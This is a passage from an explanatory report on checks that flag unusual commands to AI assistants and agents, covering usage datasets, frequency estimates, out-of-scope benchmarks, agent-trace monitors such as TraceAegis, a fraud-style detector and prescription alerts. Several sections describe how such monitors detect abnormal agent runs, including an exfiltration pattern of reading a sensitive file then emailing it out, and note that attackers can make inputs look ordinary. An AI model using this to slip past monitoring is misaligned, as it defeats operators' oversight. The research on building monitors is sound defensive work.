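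Researchers outside the companies often use WildChat, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record the conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that the set holds 1,039,785 conversations from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024. That study used only the English conversations and excluded those with explicit, adversarial or unclassifiable content. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of similar size collected from public demonstration sites for 25 models.

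The open datasets WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M both have oddities that would carry over into a baseline built from them. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period. The paper ends its analysis before September 2024 to avoid most of this traffic, which did not look like people talking to a chatbot.

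### From conversations to commands

Nearly all of these figures describe conversations, while a typicality check applies to commands that act on the world. About 40 per cent of ChatGPT messages count as "doing" rather than asking or expressing, but "doing" means the user wants some output, such as a draft email, which reaches no one else until the user sends it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that actions such as booking travel or managing subscriptions don't yet show up in conversational usage data. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examined 177,000 tools that agents can call, likewise found little earlier evidence on how much people use agents that act. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) does study an agent, but it is Codex, which OpenAI designed for software development.

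The Comet study comes closest to what this check needs. Yang and colleagues count a query as agentic only if the agent takes control of the browser or acts in another application, such as an email client or calendar. They exclude web searches by the assistant because these change nothing.

Much of what people ask Comet's agent to do is harmless. The most common task is help with course exercises, at 9.4 per cent of queries, followed by summarising research (6.7 per cent), creating or editing documents (6.6 per cent) and searching for products (6.4 per cent). Among the top ten, only editing documents and managing account settings clearly make changes the user might regret, though help with exercises may also include entering answers. Sending emails, deleting emails, making purchases and trading shares are listed separately among the 90 tasks, but none is in the top ten. The baseline will therefore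 probably have the least data on the commands where a mistake would do the most damage.

The researchers also removed the few queries that triggered more than one action call, to make the user's intent easier to infer. That makes sense for a study of common uses, but a baseline built from the remaining queries would lack some of the complicated commands, which people can phrase badly in more ways.

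### Deciding what counts as the same request

A designer can count requests at four levels, and the egg timer set for seven hours looks different at each:

| Unit | What the designer counts | The seven-hour egg timer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Set an egg timer for seven hours", word for word | Rare, but so is almost any full sentence |
| Intent | Requests to set a timer | Very common |
| Intent with its details | Egg timers set for seven hours | Very rare |
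| Effect on the world | Alarms that go off at two in the morning | Rare, if the user gave the order at seven in the evening |

If the baseline counts requests by wording, those from polite or long-winded people look unusual. Counting by intent avoids this, but it hides a misinterpreted timer command, because people set timers often. The task list for Comet has the same weakness, since it would record both deleting one newsletter and deleting a whole mailbox as "delete or unsubscribe emails". The list suits a study of what people use the agent for, but a check on commands would also need to record what the agent deletes, how much of it, and whether the user can get it back.

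The best unit to count is usually the intent together with its details, provided the details are grouped into broad enough bands. If the designer counts every email address separately, nearly every message goes to a rare recipient. It is better to record whether the address belongs to the sender's company and whether the message goes to one person or to hundreds. For a payment, the band could be the order of magnitude of the amount.

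Effects are harder to record because the system has to predict them, but they include information the other units leave out. Turning off every light one by one and cutting the power at the main switch are different commands that leave the house equally dark. A baseline of effects would count them together for that shared result, but would also include the stopped freezer as an effect of cutting the power, which few people ask for.

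### Grouping requests and counting users

Grouping text usually starts with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Yang and colleagues computed embeddings for a random sample of queries and used K-means clustering, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups around central points. They summarised each group, then merged, split and relabelled groups by hand. When too many queries fell under "Other", they repeated the process on those queries to find missing categories. A classifier then assigned every query to a category on the finished list.

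Anthropic's Clio works similarly. As *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes it, a language model extracts a short description of what the user asked for and strips out personal details. Clio then clusters the descriptions, removes small clusters and summarises the rest. A second model grades how well each summary protects privacy, from 1 to 5. The original system also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy.

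Classification errors distort rare categories most. On 1,000 test queries, Perplexity's classifier agreed with the reference label 89 per cent of the time for the topic and 81 per cent for the task. Suppose 100 of 100,000 queries belong to a rare task and the classifier labels all of them correctly. If it also wrongly assigns one in a thousand of the other queries to that task, the task appears about twice as common as it is, which could make a dangerous command look fairly ordinary.

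When an assistant produces formal commands, its interpreter has already separated the action from the details, so the designer can group commands by those fields without clustering sentences. This also keeps "turn the heating on" apart from "turn the heating off", which may have similar embeddings because their wording is similar.

The designer then has to decide how much weight to give each user's requests. The first group with access to Comet made up 4.3 per cent of its users but sent 18.9 per cent of the agent queries. Counting every query equally would give this group more than four times as much weight in the baseline as its share of users. If each user instead contributes a total weight of one, a person who sends 500 commands a week has no more influence than a person who sends five. This also makes it harder for one malfunctioning script to make a strange command look common.

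### Taking account of circumstances

The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index shows that what people ask for varies with the time of day, the day of the week and the date. People asked for recipes 2.3 times as often at six in the evening as on average. Personal use rose from around 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

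Common requests also vary by language. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) sorted WildChat conversations by type of use and found that searching for information was predominant in Dutch, Portuguese and Russian, while requests for support were the majority in German, English and Japanese. The paper cautions that WildChat may not represent real use in each language, because its users accepted free access in exchange for their data.

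Each added circumstance divides the data further. Splitting 100,000 commands by hour of the day, weekday or weekend, five languages and three products gives 720 cells, with an average of about 139 commands each. A command with an overall share of 0.2 per cent would turn up about once in every four cells, so its absence from one cell would not show that it is unusual there.

The usual solution is to blend the figure for the cell with the overall one:

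*p*(*c*|*x*) = (*n*(*c*,*x*) + *m* · *p*(*c*)) / (*n*(*x*) + *m*).

Here *n*(*x*) is the number of commands logged in circumstances *x*, *n*(*c*,*x*) is how many of them were *c*, and *m* sets the weight given to the overall share *p*(*c*). Suppose people order takeaway food in 0.2 per cent of all commands, but in 5 of the 139 commands logged early on Friday evenings. The raw share for that time is 3.6 per cent, which could be due to chance. With *m* at 500, the blended share is 6/639, or 0.9 per cent. As more commands are logged for that time, the blended share approaches the raw one. A designer could use the same formula to blend in a user's own history.

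### Commands that nobody has given before

Suppose a log holds 100,000 commands and 8,000 of them occur exactly once. To estimate how many of the next commands will be new, take each logged command in turn, pretend that it hasn't arrived yet, and look for it among the other 99,999. It will be missing only if it occurs once, and that happens 8,000 times in 100,000. About 8 per cent of the next commands should therefore be new. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which bears the names of the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

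*P*(new) ≈ *N*₁/*N*,

where *N*₁ is the number of commands that occur once and *N* is the size of the log.

A rule that flags every command never logged before would flag about 800 of the next 10,000. If 2 per cent of commands are misinterpreted, only 200 of those 10,000 are wrong, so at most a quarter of the flags could be correct. The actual share would be lower, because some mistakes, such as "turn off all lights", produce commands that are already in the log.

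A stricter rule flags more commands. The chance that the next command has occurred exactly once before is about 2 · *N*₂/*N*, where *N*₂ is the number of different commands that occur twice. If *N*₂ is 3,000, this chance is 6 per cent, and a rule that flags any command seen fewer than twice before would flag 14 per cent of all commands.

The estimate can be too low for new users. Someone who tells the assistant every morning to mist the orchids adds that command to the log hundreds of times, but nobody else may ever have given it. To see how the check would treat a newcomer, the designer should leave out each user in turn and count the commands that no other user gave. If 3,000 of the 100,000 logged commands are repeats of commands that only one user gave, the estimate for newcomers rises by 3 percentage points, to 11 per cent.

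The designer still has to give unseen commands a probability, but if they all get the same one, the tail score cannot separate the sensible ones from the others. Unseen commands together account for 8 per cent of requests, and no other command is less common, so each has a tail score of 8 per cent. A threshold of 5 per cent would flag nothing, and a threshold of 8 per cent would flag every unseen command.

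It helps to build the probability from parts:

*p*(*c*) = *p*(action) · *p*(details|action).

"Set the conservatory to 19 degrees" may be missing from the log, but people often set temperatures and 19 degrees is an ordinary choice. "Set an egg timer for nine hours" may be missing too, but its duration looks odd because nearly all egg timers run for minutes. The check should compare nine hours only with other egg timers, so that it doesn't flag commands merely for being specific. This method can miss strange combinations. Forwarding mail, selecting all messages and writing to an outside address are each ordinary, so if the designer treats these details as independent, forwarding all messages to an outside address looks fairly ordinary as well.

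### Setting the threshold and keeping it current

A designer should count commands from one period and set the threshold on a later one. Testing the threshold on the log that supplied the counts gives a misleadingly good result, because every command in that log has already been counted. A "never seen before" rule would flag nothing in that log, then flag 8 per cent of commands the following week.

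That fixes the number of flags but doesn't show how many are correct. To find out, somebody has to compare a sample of flagged commands with what the users wanted. If 40 of 200 flagged commands turn out to be wrong, the share among all flagged commands is probably between 15 and 26 per cent. The designer can compare that range with *k*/*L*, the burden of a question divided by the harm of a wrong act. The result will differ between actions, so it makes little sense to use the same threshold for lights and bank transfers.

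Usage also shifts quickly enough to make old counts misleading. Between November 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic saw coursework fall from 19 to 12 per cent of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rise from 35 to 42 per cent. School holidays explain part of the fall, and an influx of casual users helped raise personal use. On ChatGPT, messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent of the total in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* names multimedia as the fastest-growing use, at 7.8 per cent of messages.

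Nearly all the job tasks in Anthropic's February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so the list of tasks was close to complete, though the tasks' shares of requests had changed. A designer could probably keep the same categories for some time and update the counts often.

One way to refresh a baseline is to reduce the weight of old commands, for example by half every week, which keeps the total weight equal to about ten days of commands. An assistant that handles 10,000 commands a day would have roughly 100,000 in its baseline however long it had been running, and its share of new commands could never fall far below the 8 per cent in the earlier example. Slower decay reduces false alarms on rare requests but makes the baseline slower to reflect new habits. Neither setting works for tax day, for which the best guide is the same week a year earlier.

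New features must be handled separately, because on the day of release every command that uses them is new. Yang and colleagues ended their sample on 22 October 2025 because Perplexity began releasing a new version of the agent the next day, which could have changed how people used it. Operators could collect counts from a test group before the release, or switch the typicality check off for the new feature until enough people have used it.

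### Past mistakes in the log

Logs record what the system understood, which is not always what people meant. With *r*(*c*) and *q*(*c*) again the shares of correct and wrong interpretations that come out as *c*, and *b* the base rate, the log shows

(1 − *b*) · *r*(*c*) + *b* · *q*(*c*).

With the invented figures for the seven-hour egg timer (0.001 per cent for *r*, 0.1 per cent for *q* and 2 per cent for *b*), the logged share is about 0.003 per cent. This is three times the correct share, because two thirds of the seven-hour egg timers in the log are mistakes. An error therefore looks more normal in the log when the system makes it more often.

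If the interpreter also learns from the log, its mistakes can lead to more mistakes. In the earlier example, people asked for "hall" in 1 per cent of requests and "all" in 4 per cent, and after an unclear sound "hall" was 60 per cent likely. Suppose the assistant mishears one "hall" in five as "all". The log then shows 0.8 and 4.2 per cent, and an interpreter that relies on it calculates only a 53 per cent chance of "hall" after the same sound. If it mishears one in three, the chance drops to 48 per cent. The interpreter then picks "all" whenever it hears that sound, and adds another false "all" to the log each time the person said "hall".

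Perplexity's data already contain errors of this kind, because the log counts a query as agentic only if the software predicts that the user wants an action. In validation tests, the classifier for browser control had a precision and a recall of 0.90, so about one in ten of the queries it passed to the agent didn't need an agent, and it missed about one in ten of the queries that did.

Designers can discard commands that the user cancelled, reversed or rephrased within about a minute. This removes the mistakes that users noticed and corrected. To estimate how many mistakes remain, reviewers would have to compare a random sample of recordings with the logged commands, which is slow and intrudes on users' privacy.

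### Rare requests that privacy rules remove

Clio removes clusters with too few conversations or too few users. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. In a sample of a million conversations, that would remove any cluster with a share below 0.005 per cent. It would remove the seven-hour egg timer, with about 30 logged requests, and also the sensible request for a greenhouse at 31 degrees, with about 10. Both requests might remain in larger clusters such as "setting timers" or "controlling the heating", but without the details that a check needs. The minimum number of users can also exclude a request that one person makes a thousand times.

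OpenAI's public figures have similar gaps, because the company leaves out countries with insufficient data and shows figures for regions within a country only where its privacy thresholds allow. Both the ChatGPT and Comet samples exclude users who opt out of model training, and these users may well make different requests from those who don't.

Deleting small groups also makes the Good-Turing estimate unusable. Removing every command that occurred only once makes *N*₁ zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of seeing a new command. Anyone who built a check from such a published dataset would conclude that the data covered every command, and the check would keep flagging legitimate requests.

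The rules are justified because a very specific request can identify the person who made it. *Clio* (2024) also acknowledges that personal details might get past several safeguards at once, or that grouped data might reveal something sensitive about a whole community. Operators can reduce the damage to the baseline without publishing more. They can record *N*₁ and *N* before deleting anything, since two totals don't identify anyone. They can also merge a small group into the next larger one so that its requests still count. If its privacy policy allows, the company can run the check internally on fuller counts.

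### Asking a language model instead

An operator without logs could ask a language model how common a request is. The model might estimate how many of 10,000 commands to a home assistant would set an egg timer for seven hours, or it might write several thousand imaginary commands so the operator can count how many make that request. This would put no user's data at risk, and the model could give an answer even for commands that appear in no log.

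Language models learn largely from what people write, and people don't write about their activities in proportion to how often they do them. Chatterji and colleagues describe a 2025 estimate, compiled from online articles and posts on sites such as Reddit and Quora, that ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. In their own sample of ChatGPT messages, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent, and games and role play for another 0.4 per cent. A model trained on those articles and posts could easily overestimate how common these uses are.

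Self-reports are also an uncertain guide. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users with usage data. In occupations where Claude did more of the tasks, people also said that AI could do more of their work, but the reported shares were consistently larger than the observed ones. Part of the gap arises because AI could do more than people use it for, and because the survey reached heavier users. If language models learn a similar pattern from text, they may rank requests fairly well by how common they are but still get the frequencies wrong. Such a model might be good enough for a check that needs only a rough ranking, but not for one that has to keep false alarms to a fixed rate.

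Models have done better at sorting requests. Perplexity's classifier matched the reference labels for 81 to 89 per cent of queries, depending on the level. This suggests using a model to assign each command to a group, then taking the group's frequency from the logs. A model could also pick out which of the 8 per cent of commands that no log contains resemble familiar requests. A different model from the one that interpreted the command is preferable, because the two are less likely to misread it in the same way.

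An operator with some logs can test a model before relying on it by asking it to estimate the frequencies of commands the operator has already counted. Most of the test commands should be rare, because the check depends on whether the model can distinguish a request that one person in ten thousand makes from one that nobody makes on purpose. Common commands are less useful for the test, since any model will rank "turn on the lights" above "open the garage door".

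## Controlled tests of unusualness scores on commands

Measuring *h* and *f*, the shares of wrong and correct interpretations that a check flags, requires commands whose correct meaning is known. Testing a typicality check also requires data on how often people in general make each request, and few experiments have both. Ge and colleagues tried web frequencies on only 34 sentences, and older experiments with Unix commands mostly used frequencies to tell users apart. Larger tests tend to look for something easier to label than rarity, such as whether a request is beyond what the system can do.

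### Requests the system does not support

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, built a widely used test set called CLINC150. They paid crowd workers to write questions and commands as if to an AI assistant, then sorted these into 150 intents, such as transferring money or telling a joke. They also collected 1,200 requests that fit none of the 150. Some were failed attempts to write for a given intent, and workers wrote others in response to prompts on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Collecting them was laborious, because only about 69 per cent of the requests written from prompts designed to produce unsupported requests were in fact unsupported.

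The researchers tried three ways of spotting unsupported requests: training a classifier with "unsupported" as a 151st intent, putting a separate yes-or-no classifier in front of the main one, and flagging any request for which the main classifier's probability fell below a threshold. The threshold method is the closest to an unusualness score. With BERT, an early language model, it caught 52.3 per cent of unsupported requests. BERT chose the right intent for 96.2 per cent of supported requests, so it wrongly flagged at most 3.8 per cent of them.

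Rasa, a toolkit for building assistants, had the highest detection rate in the study, 66 per cent, after training on 250 unsupported requests instead of 100. In that test, it could have wrongly flagged up to 9.1 per cent of supported requests, but Larson and colleagues did not report false-alarm rates. They considered false alarms less serious because the system would only explain what it can do or ask the user to try again.

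Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They gave it the list of intents and let it answer that none applied. For comparison, they trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and a simple word-count classifier on 15,250 labelled examples. The test portion contains 4,500 supported and 1,000 unsupported requests, a split that *Agentic Clustering* (2026) also describes. The last two columns of this table are approximations calculated from the published scores.

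| System | Unsupported requests flagged (of 1,000) | Supported requests flagged (of 4,500) | Supported requests given a wrong intent and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 364 | 40 | 370 |
| RoBERTa | 581 | 10 | 170 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 856 | 160 | 330 |

Haiku caught far more unsupported requests than RoBERTa, but its false-alarm rate was 3.5 per cent, compared with about 0.2 per cent for RoBERTa. A flag from RoBERTa is therefore much stronger evidence that a request is unsupported. If 2 per cent of requests were unsupported, rather than the 18 per cent in the test, about a third of Haiku's flags would be correct, compared with about five in six of RoBERTa's.

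A longer list of intents may make it harder for large language models to detect unsupported requests. In one test in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), every large language model got better at this when the researchers shortened the list. Detection also has to lead to the right response. The voice interface in *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* could ask for clarification, but it occasionally did so unnecessarily or acted on a command it should have asked about.

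### Why unsupported does not mean misunderstood

CLINC150 contains no information about how common requests are. Every intent has 100 training examples and 30 test examples, and the researchers replaced duplicates, so changing the assistant's language appears in the dataset as often as sending a text message. A typicality check that used these counts as its baseline would score every intent as equally typical.

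The unsupported requests are often ordinary too. They include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", while "nuke all items on my todo list" is supported. Many people presumably ask about sport, so the sports question shouldn't fail a typicality check. The assistant may interpret it correctly but have no way to answer.

Haiku failed to flag 144 unsupported requests, and it gave about 330 supported ones the wrong intent without flagging them. About 70 per cent of its unflagged errors therefore involved requests that the system could handle, so even a perfect detector of unsupported requests would not catch those errors.

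Whether a request is supported also depends on the product. Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8 per cent on that app's requests and zero on the other's, because it could only answer with intents from the first app. Haiku scored 93.9 per cent on the second app when given that app's list of intents. Moving an intent between apps changes which app supports it, but not how many people want it.

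A separate experiment by Rodrigues and Vas comes closer to the hall lights problem. They turned 120 CLINC150 requests into synthetic speech, added white noise, and transcribed the result with Whisper, a speech recogniser. At the loudest noise level, the average word error rate was about 29 per cent, but Haiku still chose the right intent for 92.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 80 per cent for the word-count classifier. A better interpreter can therefore correct many transcription errors before any check runs. The experiment did not test whether Haiku's nine wrong interpretations at that noise level looked unusual, so it does not show how many of them a typicality check could catch.

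### What is normal for an agent

An AI agent that uses tools to complete a task leaves a longer record than a single command does. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used such records to learn how an agent normally works. One of their test agents helps patients prepare for a clinic visit. It reads a description of the symptoms, looks up matching keywords, gets a list of suitable departments from a triage service and fetches a checklist from each department.

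TraceAegis works from a log of the tools the agent called, with their inputs and outputs. It sorts the tools into levels by the order in which the agent uses them, then splits each run into short units. If a patient has ankle pain and psychological discomfort, TraceAegis splits the run into one unit that leads to orthopaedics and another that leads to psychiatry, so it doesn't matter which department the agent contacts first. A language model then turns the units into rules. For example, it can combine a referral for knee pain and one for arm pain into a rule that either symptom may lead to orthopaedics.

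TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains a unit that never appeared in the normal runs. If every unit has appeared before, it compares the conditions with its rules and flags the run if they don't match.

The benchmark has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents. Half of the abnormal runs contain unfamiliar sequences, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half follow familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain. The published scores imply that the test used 300 of the normal runs. These are the results for the clinic agent when TraceAegis used the language model DeepSeek-V3, together with those for the model alone:

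| Method | Abnormal runs flagged (of 300) | Normal runs flagged (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 233 | 15 |
| TraceAegis | 289 | 10 |
| TraceAegis without the short units | 271 | 146 |
| TraceAegis without the rules on conditions | 275 | 31 |

Without the short units, the false-alarm rate rose from about 3 to 49 per cent. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the rules then mixed several kinds of clinic visit and left out symptoms. A typicality check could fail the same way if its designer grouped commands badly.

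The second agent handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. With the same language model, TraceAegis flagged all 150 unfamiliar sequences, 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, and about 7 per cent of normal runs. With a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, it flagged only 64 of the 150 familiar sequences. This is discouraging for typicality checks, because interpreters' mistakes tend to look like familiar commands. TraceAegis flagged familiar sequences by comparing each action with the circumstances that led to it, which is closer to an instruction-match check than to a count of popular requests.

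Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for security weaknesses. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 runs that testers had deliberately altered. They didn't report a false-alarm rate for this trial, so it's unclear how often the company's staff would have had to investigate normal runs.

TraceAegis learns what is normal for an agent, which can differ greatly from what is normal for users. A patient's extremely rare complaint may lead to a routine series of tool calls, and TraceAegis flags a very common request if the agent handles it in the wrong order. The first stage also records only whether a sequence has occurred, not how often. New runs can add sequences to the profile but never remove any, so a bad run in the training data would make its sequence permanently acceptable.

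*Trajectory Guard* (2026) compares two ways of detecting abnormal agent runs. The first averages the embeddings of a run's steps and looks for outliers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect detection, stayed below 0.70. The second uses a model trained to judge whether a run matches its task. It reached an F1 of about 0.82 but transferred poorly between formats of agent records. The researchers attribute the first result to averaging, which hides one strange step among many normal ones. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out better measures of unusualness, but it suggests that the user's request contains useful information that outlier detection doesn't use.

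Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, borrowed companies' methods for detecting payment fraud and stolen accounts. Their detector computes 42 features from a session with an agent, such as how many of the last three turns used a high-risk tool. It also records whether an email recipient or a file is new compared with a profile built from harmless sessions. This novelty test is the part most like a typicality check, but Yu and colleagues did not report its results separately.

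One study generated 12,000 sessions from templates and tested a detector on 1,200 harmless sessions and 1,200 attacks, scoring every turn. The detector flagged 66 per cent of the turns in attack sessions, and 90 per cent of its flags were correct. If half of all turns came from attacks, it wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of harmless turns. A single flag in time is enough to stop an attack, so the detector stopped 92 per cent of attacks before they did damage, compared with 15 per cent for a model that looked only at the current prompt.

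The artificial data probably helped the detector. The attacks followed four patterns, and Yu and colleagues designed several features to match them. In one pattern, the attacker reads a sensitive file and then emails it to an outsider, and one feature counts the turns between the two actions. No real users took part, so the false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how often the detector would flag legitimate but unusual work, such as sending confidential accounts to a new accountant. Someone who chooses the input can also make it look ordinary, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge for individual prompts.

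### Showing the user a paraphrase

A typicality check also needs a way to respond when it flags a command. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023), in *Did You Mean...?*, tested the DidYouMean system, which restates a doubtful command and asks the user whether it is right. The system flags commands based on the interpreter's confidence rather than how common they are, but a typicality check could use the same kind of question.

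The interpreter translates a request into a small program in several steps, and its confidence in the program is the lowest probability it assigns to any step. A second model then translates the program back into an English sentence. If the user accepts the sentence, the system can either run that program or interpret the sentence as a new request and run the result. Interpreting the sentence can help because it may lack the typing errors and odd phrasing of the user's request.

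Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme tested this on 100 programs from a collection of conversations with a digital assistant. They drew equal numbers from ten confidence bands, all below 0.6, so that the sample would include plenty of mistakes. Three crowd workers judged each paraphrase by majority vote. The number of correct programs in the table is derived from the published figures.

| Method | Wrong programs run | Correct programs run |
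|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 67 | 33 |
| Run only programs with sufficient confidence (the best threshold was 0.40) | 16 | 16 |
| Run the original program if the paraphrase is accepted | 37 | 31 |
| Interpret the accepted paraphrase afresh | 28 | 40 |

The confidence threshold stopped 51 of the 67 wrong programs, but also 17 of the 33 correct ones. Asking about a paraphrase stopped only 30 wrong programs, but just two correct ones. Interpreting the accepted paraphrases again did better still, leaving 28 wrong programs and producing more correct ones than the interpreter did at first.

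Even so, people accepted the paraphrases of more than half the wrong programs. If the system runs the original program whenever someone accepts its paraphrase, a question catches only a share *s* of about 0.45 of mistakes. The error probability needed to justify a question is then about 2.2 times what it would be if people caught every mistake. Real users might do better than the crowd workers, who were judging other people's requests, but they might also do worse, because they want to finish quickly and aren't paid to read carefully.

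Some mistakes were hard to see because two different programs could produce equivalent paraphrases. This problem was clearer in a second experiment, in which Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme showed people up to ten paraphrases per request and asked them to choose one or rewrite the request. People rewrote seven of the 100 requests. For the other 93, their choices corrected five of the 39 wrong programs but made four of the 54 correct ones wrong. A yes-or-no question seems more promising, especially for mistakes that are obvious once stated, such as "an egg timer for seven hours", which anyone who meant seven minutes has a fair chance of noticing.

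Later work still uses confirmation and confidence scores. *AdaHome* (2026) describes a smart-home assistant that sorts commands into direct, indirect and ambiguous ones, and asks for confirmation before carrying out the ambiguous ones. It also learns the user's preferences from the answers. "Turn off all lights" names both the devices and the action, so AdaHome would presumably treat it as direct and run it without asking, even if it had misheard "hall" as "all". *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how well different confidence scores predict whether a language model has called the right function. The results could help a system decide when to show a paraphrase.

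### Ordinary requests meant for someone else

Some wrong commands come from speech that the assistant should have ignored. *Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can tell when a person is asking them for something. Its benchmark has 2,078 scenes, of which 1,631 contain a request to the assistant and 447 do not. In the scenes without a request, a voice on television may ask a question, or someone may give an instruction to another person or a pet. Other scenes include jokes, quotations and requests that the speaker abandons.

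Eleven of the 14 models wrongly detected a request in more than half of the scenes without one. Gemini 3.7 Flash made this error least often, in 16 per cent of sound-only scenes and 27.5 per cent of scenes with sound and video. Seed 2.0 Lite made it in about 80 per cent of both, although it was the best at working out what people wanted in the sound-only scenes. On average, the hardest categories were speech from the wrong source, such as a television or a person in the background, and speech meant for someone else. Wording that resembled a request raised the error rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points.

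The benchmark doesn't include a typicality check. Such a check would probably accept many of these false requests, no matter how good its baseline is, because "Turn off the lights" is an equally common command whether it comes from a user or a character in a television drama.

Chen and colleagues deliberately selected scenes in which the words alone would not show whether someone was asking the assistant for something. They generated most of the scripts with a language model, and a separate review step rejected those whose final utterance was obviously not a request to the assistant. The error rates are therefore probably higher than in an ordinary living room, where much of the background speech sounds nothing like a command. The problem also occurs with recordings of real people. Thirty actors performed scenes for the benchmark, and in a comparison of five models on Chinese scenes with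 video, four made more false detections on the actors' recordings than on the generated ones. The fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a false detection rate of 34.7 per cent on the actors' recordings and 40.9 per cent on the generated ones.

The surrounding conversation can help a model avoid false detections even without the sound. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 only transcripts, sentence timings and the assistant's earlier replies. In the sound-only scenes, it wrongly detected a request 40.4 per cent of the time, less often than 11 of the 14 models that received the audio. The transcript often wasn't enough in the scenes with video, where GPT-5.4 wrongly detected a request 73.4 per cent of the time.

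## Checks in service in hospitals, trading and AI agents

Some hospitals already run something close to a typicality check on prescriptions. Software learns from past records what doctors prescribe in a given situation, then flags a new order that is very unlikely for that kind of patient. *Better medicine through machine learning* calls this method anomaly detection. The baseline comes from doctors' orders instead of requests to an assistant, and it has to account for circumstances, since a normal dose for an adult can be an overdose for a child.

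### Prescriptions that are unusual for the patient

Leaving out an important circumstance weakens the check. DDC-Outlier, which researchers tested in Porto Alegre, Brazil, looks for prescriptions with unusual doses or daily frequencies. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* criticizes it for ignoring age and weight, although doctors adjust doses for both. It could fail to flag an adult's dose ordered for a toddler.

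Hauskrecht and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, tested whether unusual decisions tend to be mistakes. They used the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients and asked a panel of experts to judge 222 alerts. The share of alerts that the experts considered justified ranged from 25 to 66 per cent and was highest for the most unusual decisions, so rarity was a sign of error, at least in this setting.

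The Israeli system MedAware has gone further into daily use. In a study by Segal and colleagues, which *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* summarises, MedAware analysed 78,017 prescriptions and raised 282 alerts, about one for every 277 prescriptions. Doctors stopped or changed 135 prescriptions as a result, equal to 48 per cent of the number of alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* gives a figure of 43 per cent for MedAware on a hospital ward.

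Two studies in Boston checked whether the alerts were right. In the first, Gordon Schiff and colleagues compared alerts with patients' charts. Three-quarters of the alerts were valid and three-quarters of those were clinically useful, or about 56 per cent of all alerts, according to *Better medicine through machine learning*. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes the second, which covered 10,668 alerts at two medical centres. Reviewers judged 79.7 per cent of a random sample clinically valid, and the centres' existing software would not have raised 68.2 per cent of the alerts. By the study's estimate, each alert for an outpatient potentially prevented more than $60 in costs. If that is roughly right, an alert that takes a doctor a minute to read is worth having.

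These results are much better than in the invented example, where four in five flags were false. But a valid alert doesn't always mean the order was wrong. A doctor may know about a risk and accept it, which is one reason fewer alerts lead to changes than are judged valid in a chart review. Some of MedAware's alerts also concern overlapping drugs or changes over time, so the figures don't measure the effect of unusualness alone.

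A change made after an alert doesn't always mean the prescription was wrong. MedGuard, another system that uses machine learning, flagged 2.28 per cent of 438,596 prescriptions, or about 10,000, and doctors accepted 56.55 per cent of its recommendations. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* explains that accepting a recommendation sometimes meant adding a missing diagnosis to the patient's record. Such an alert was useful to the hospital, but if the prescription itself was correct, a check for misinterpreted commands would have to count the alert as a false alarm.

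Older systems rely on fixed rules, such as a maximum dose, and doctors override between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of their alerts. Those with the fewest overrides may do about as well per alert as MedGuard or MedAware. MedAware's clearer advantage is that it interrupts people less. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, it raised almost a hundred times fewer alerts than the previous rule-based system, with more than eight times as many changes to prescriptions. If "eight times" means changes per alert, which seems likelier, the older system still prompted roughly twelve times as many changes in total. Some of those changes may have been trivial, but others may have corrected mistakes that MedAware missed.

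Someone has to review prescriptions that raised no alert to find out how many should have, because alert counts don't measure misses. Several hundred prescriptions raise no alert for each one that does.

### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. The order system created a basket worth $444 billion. In May 2024, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank a total of £61.6 million over the failure.

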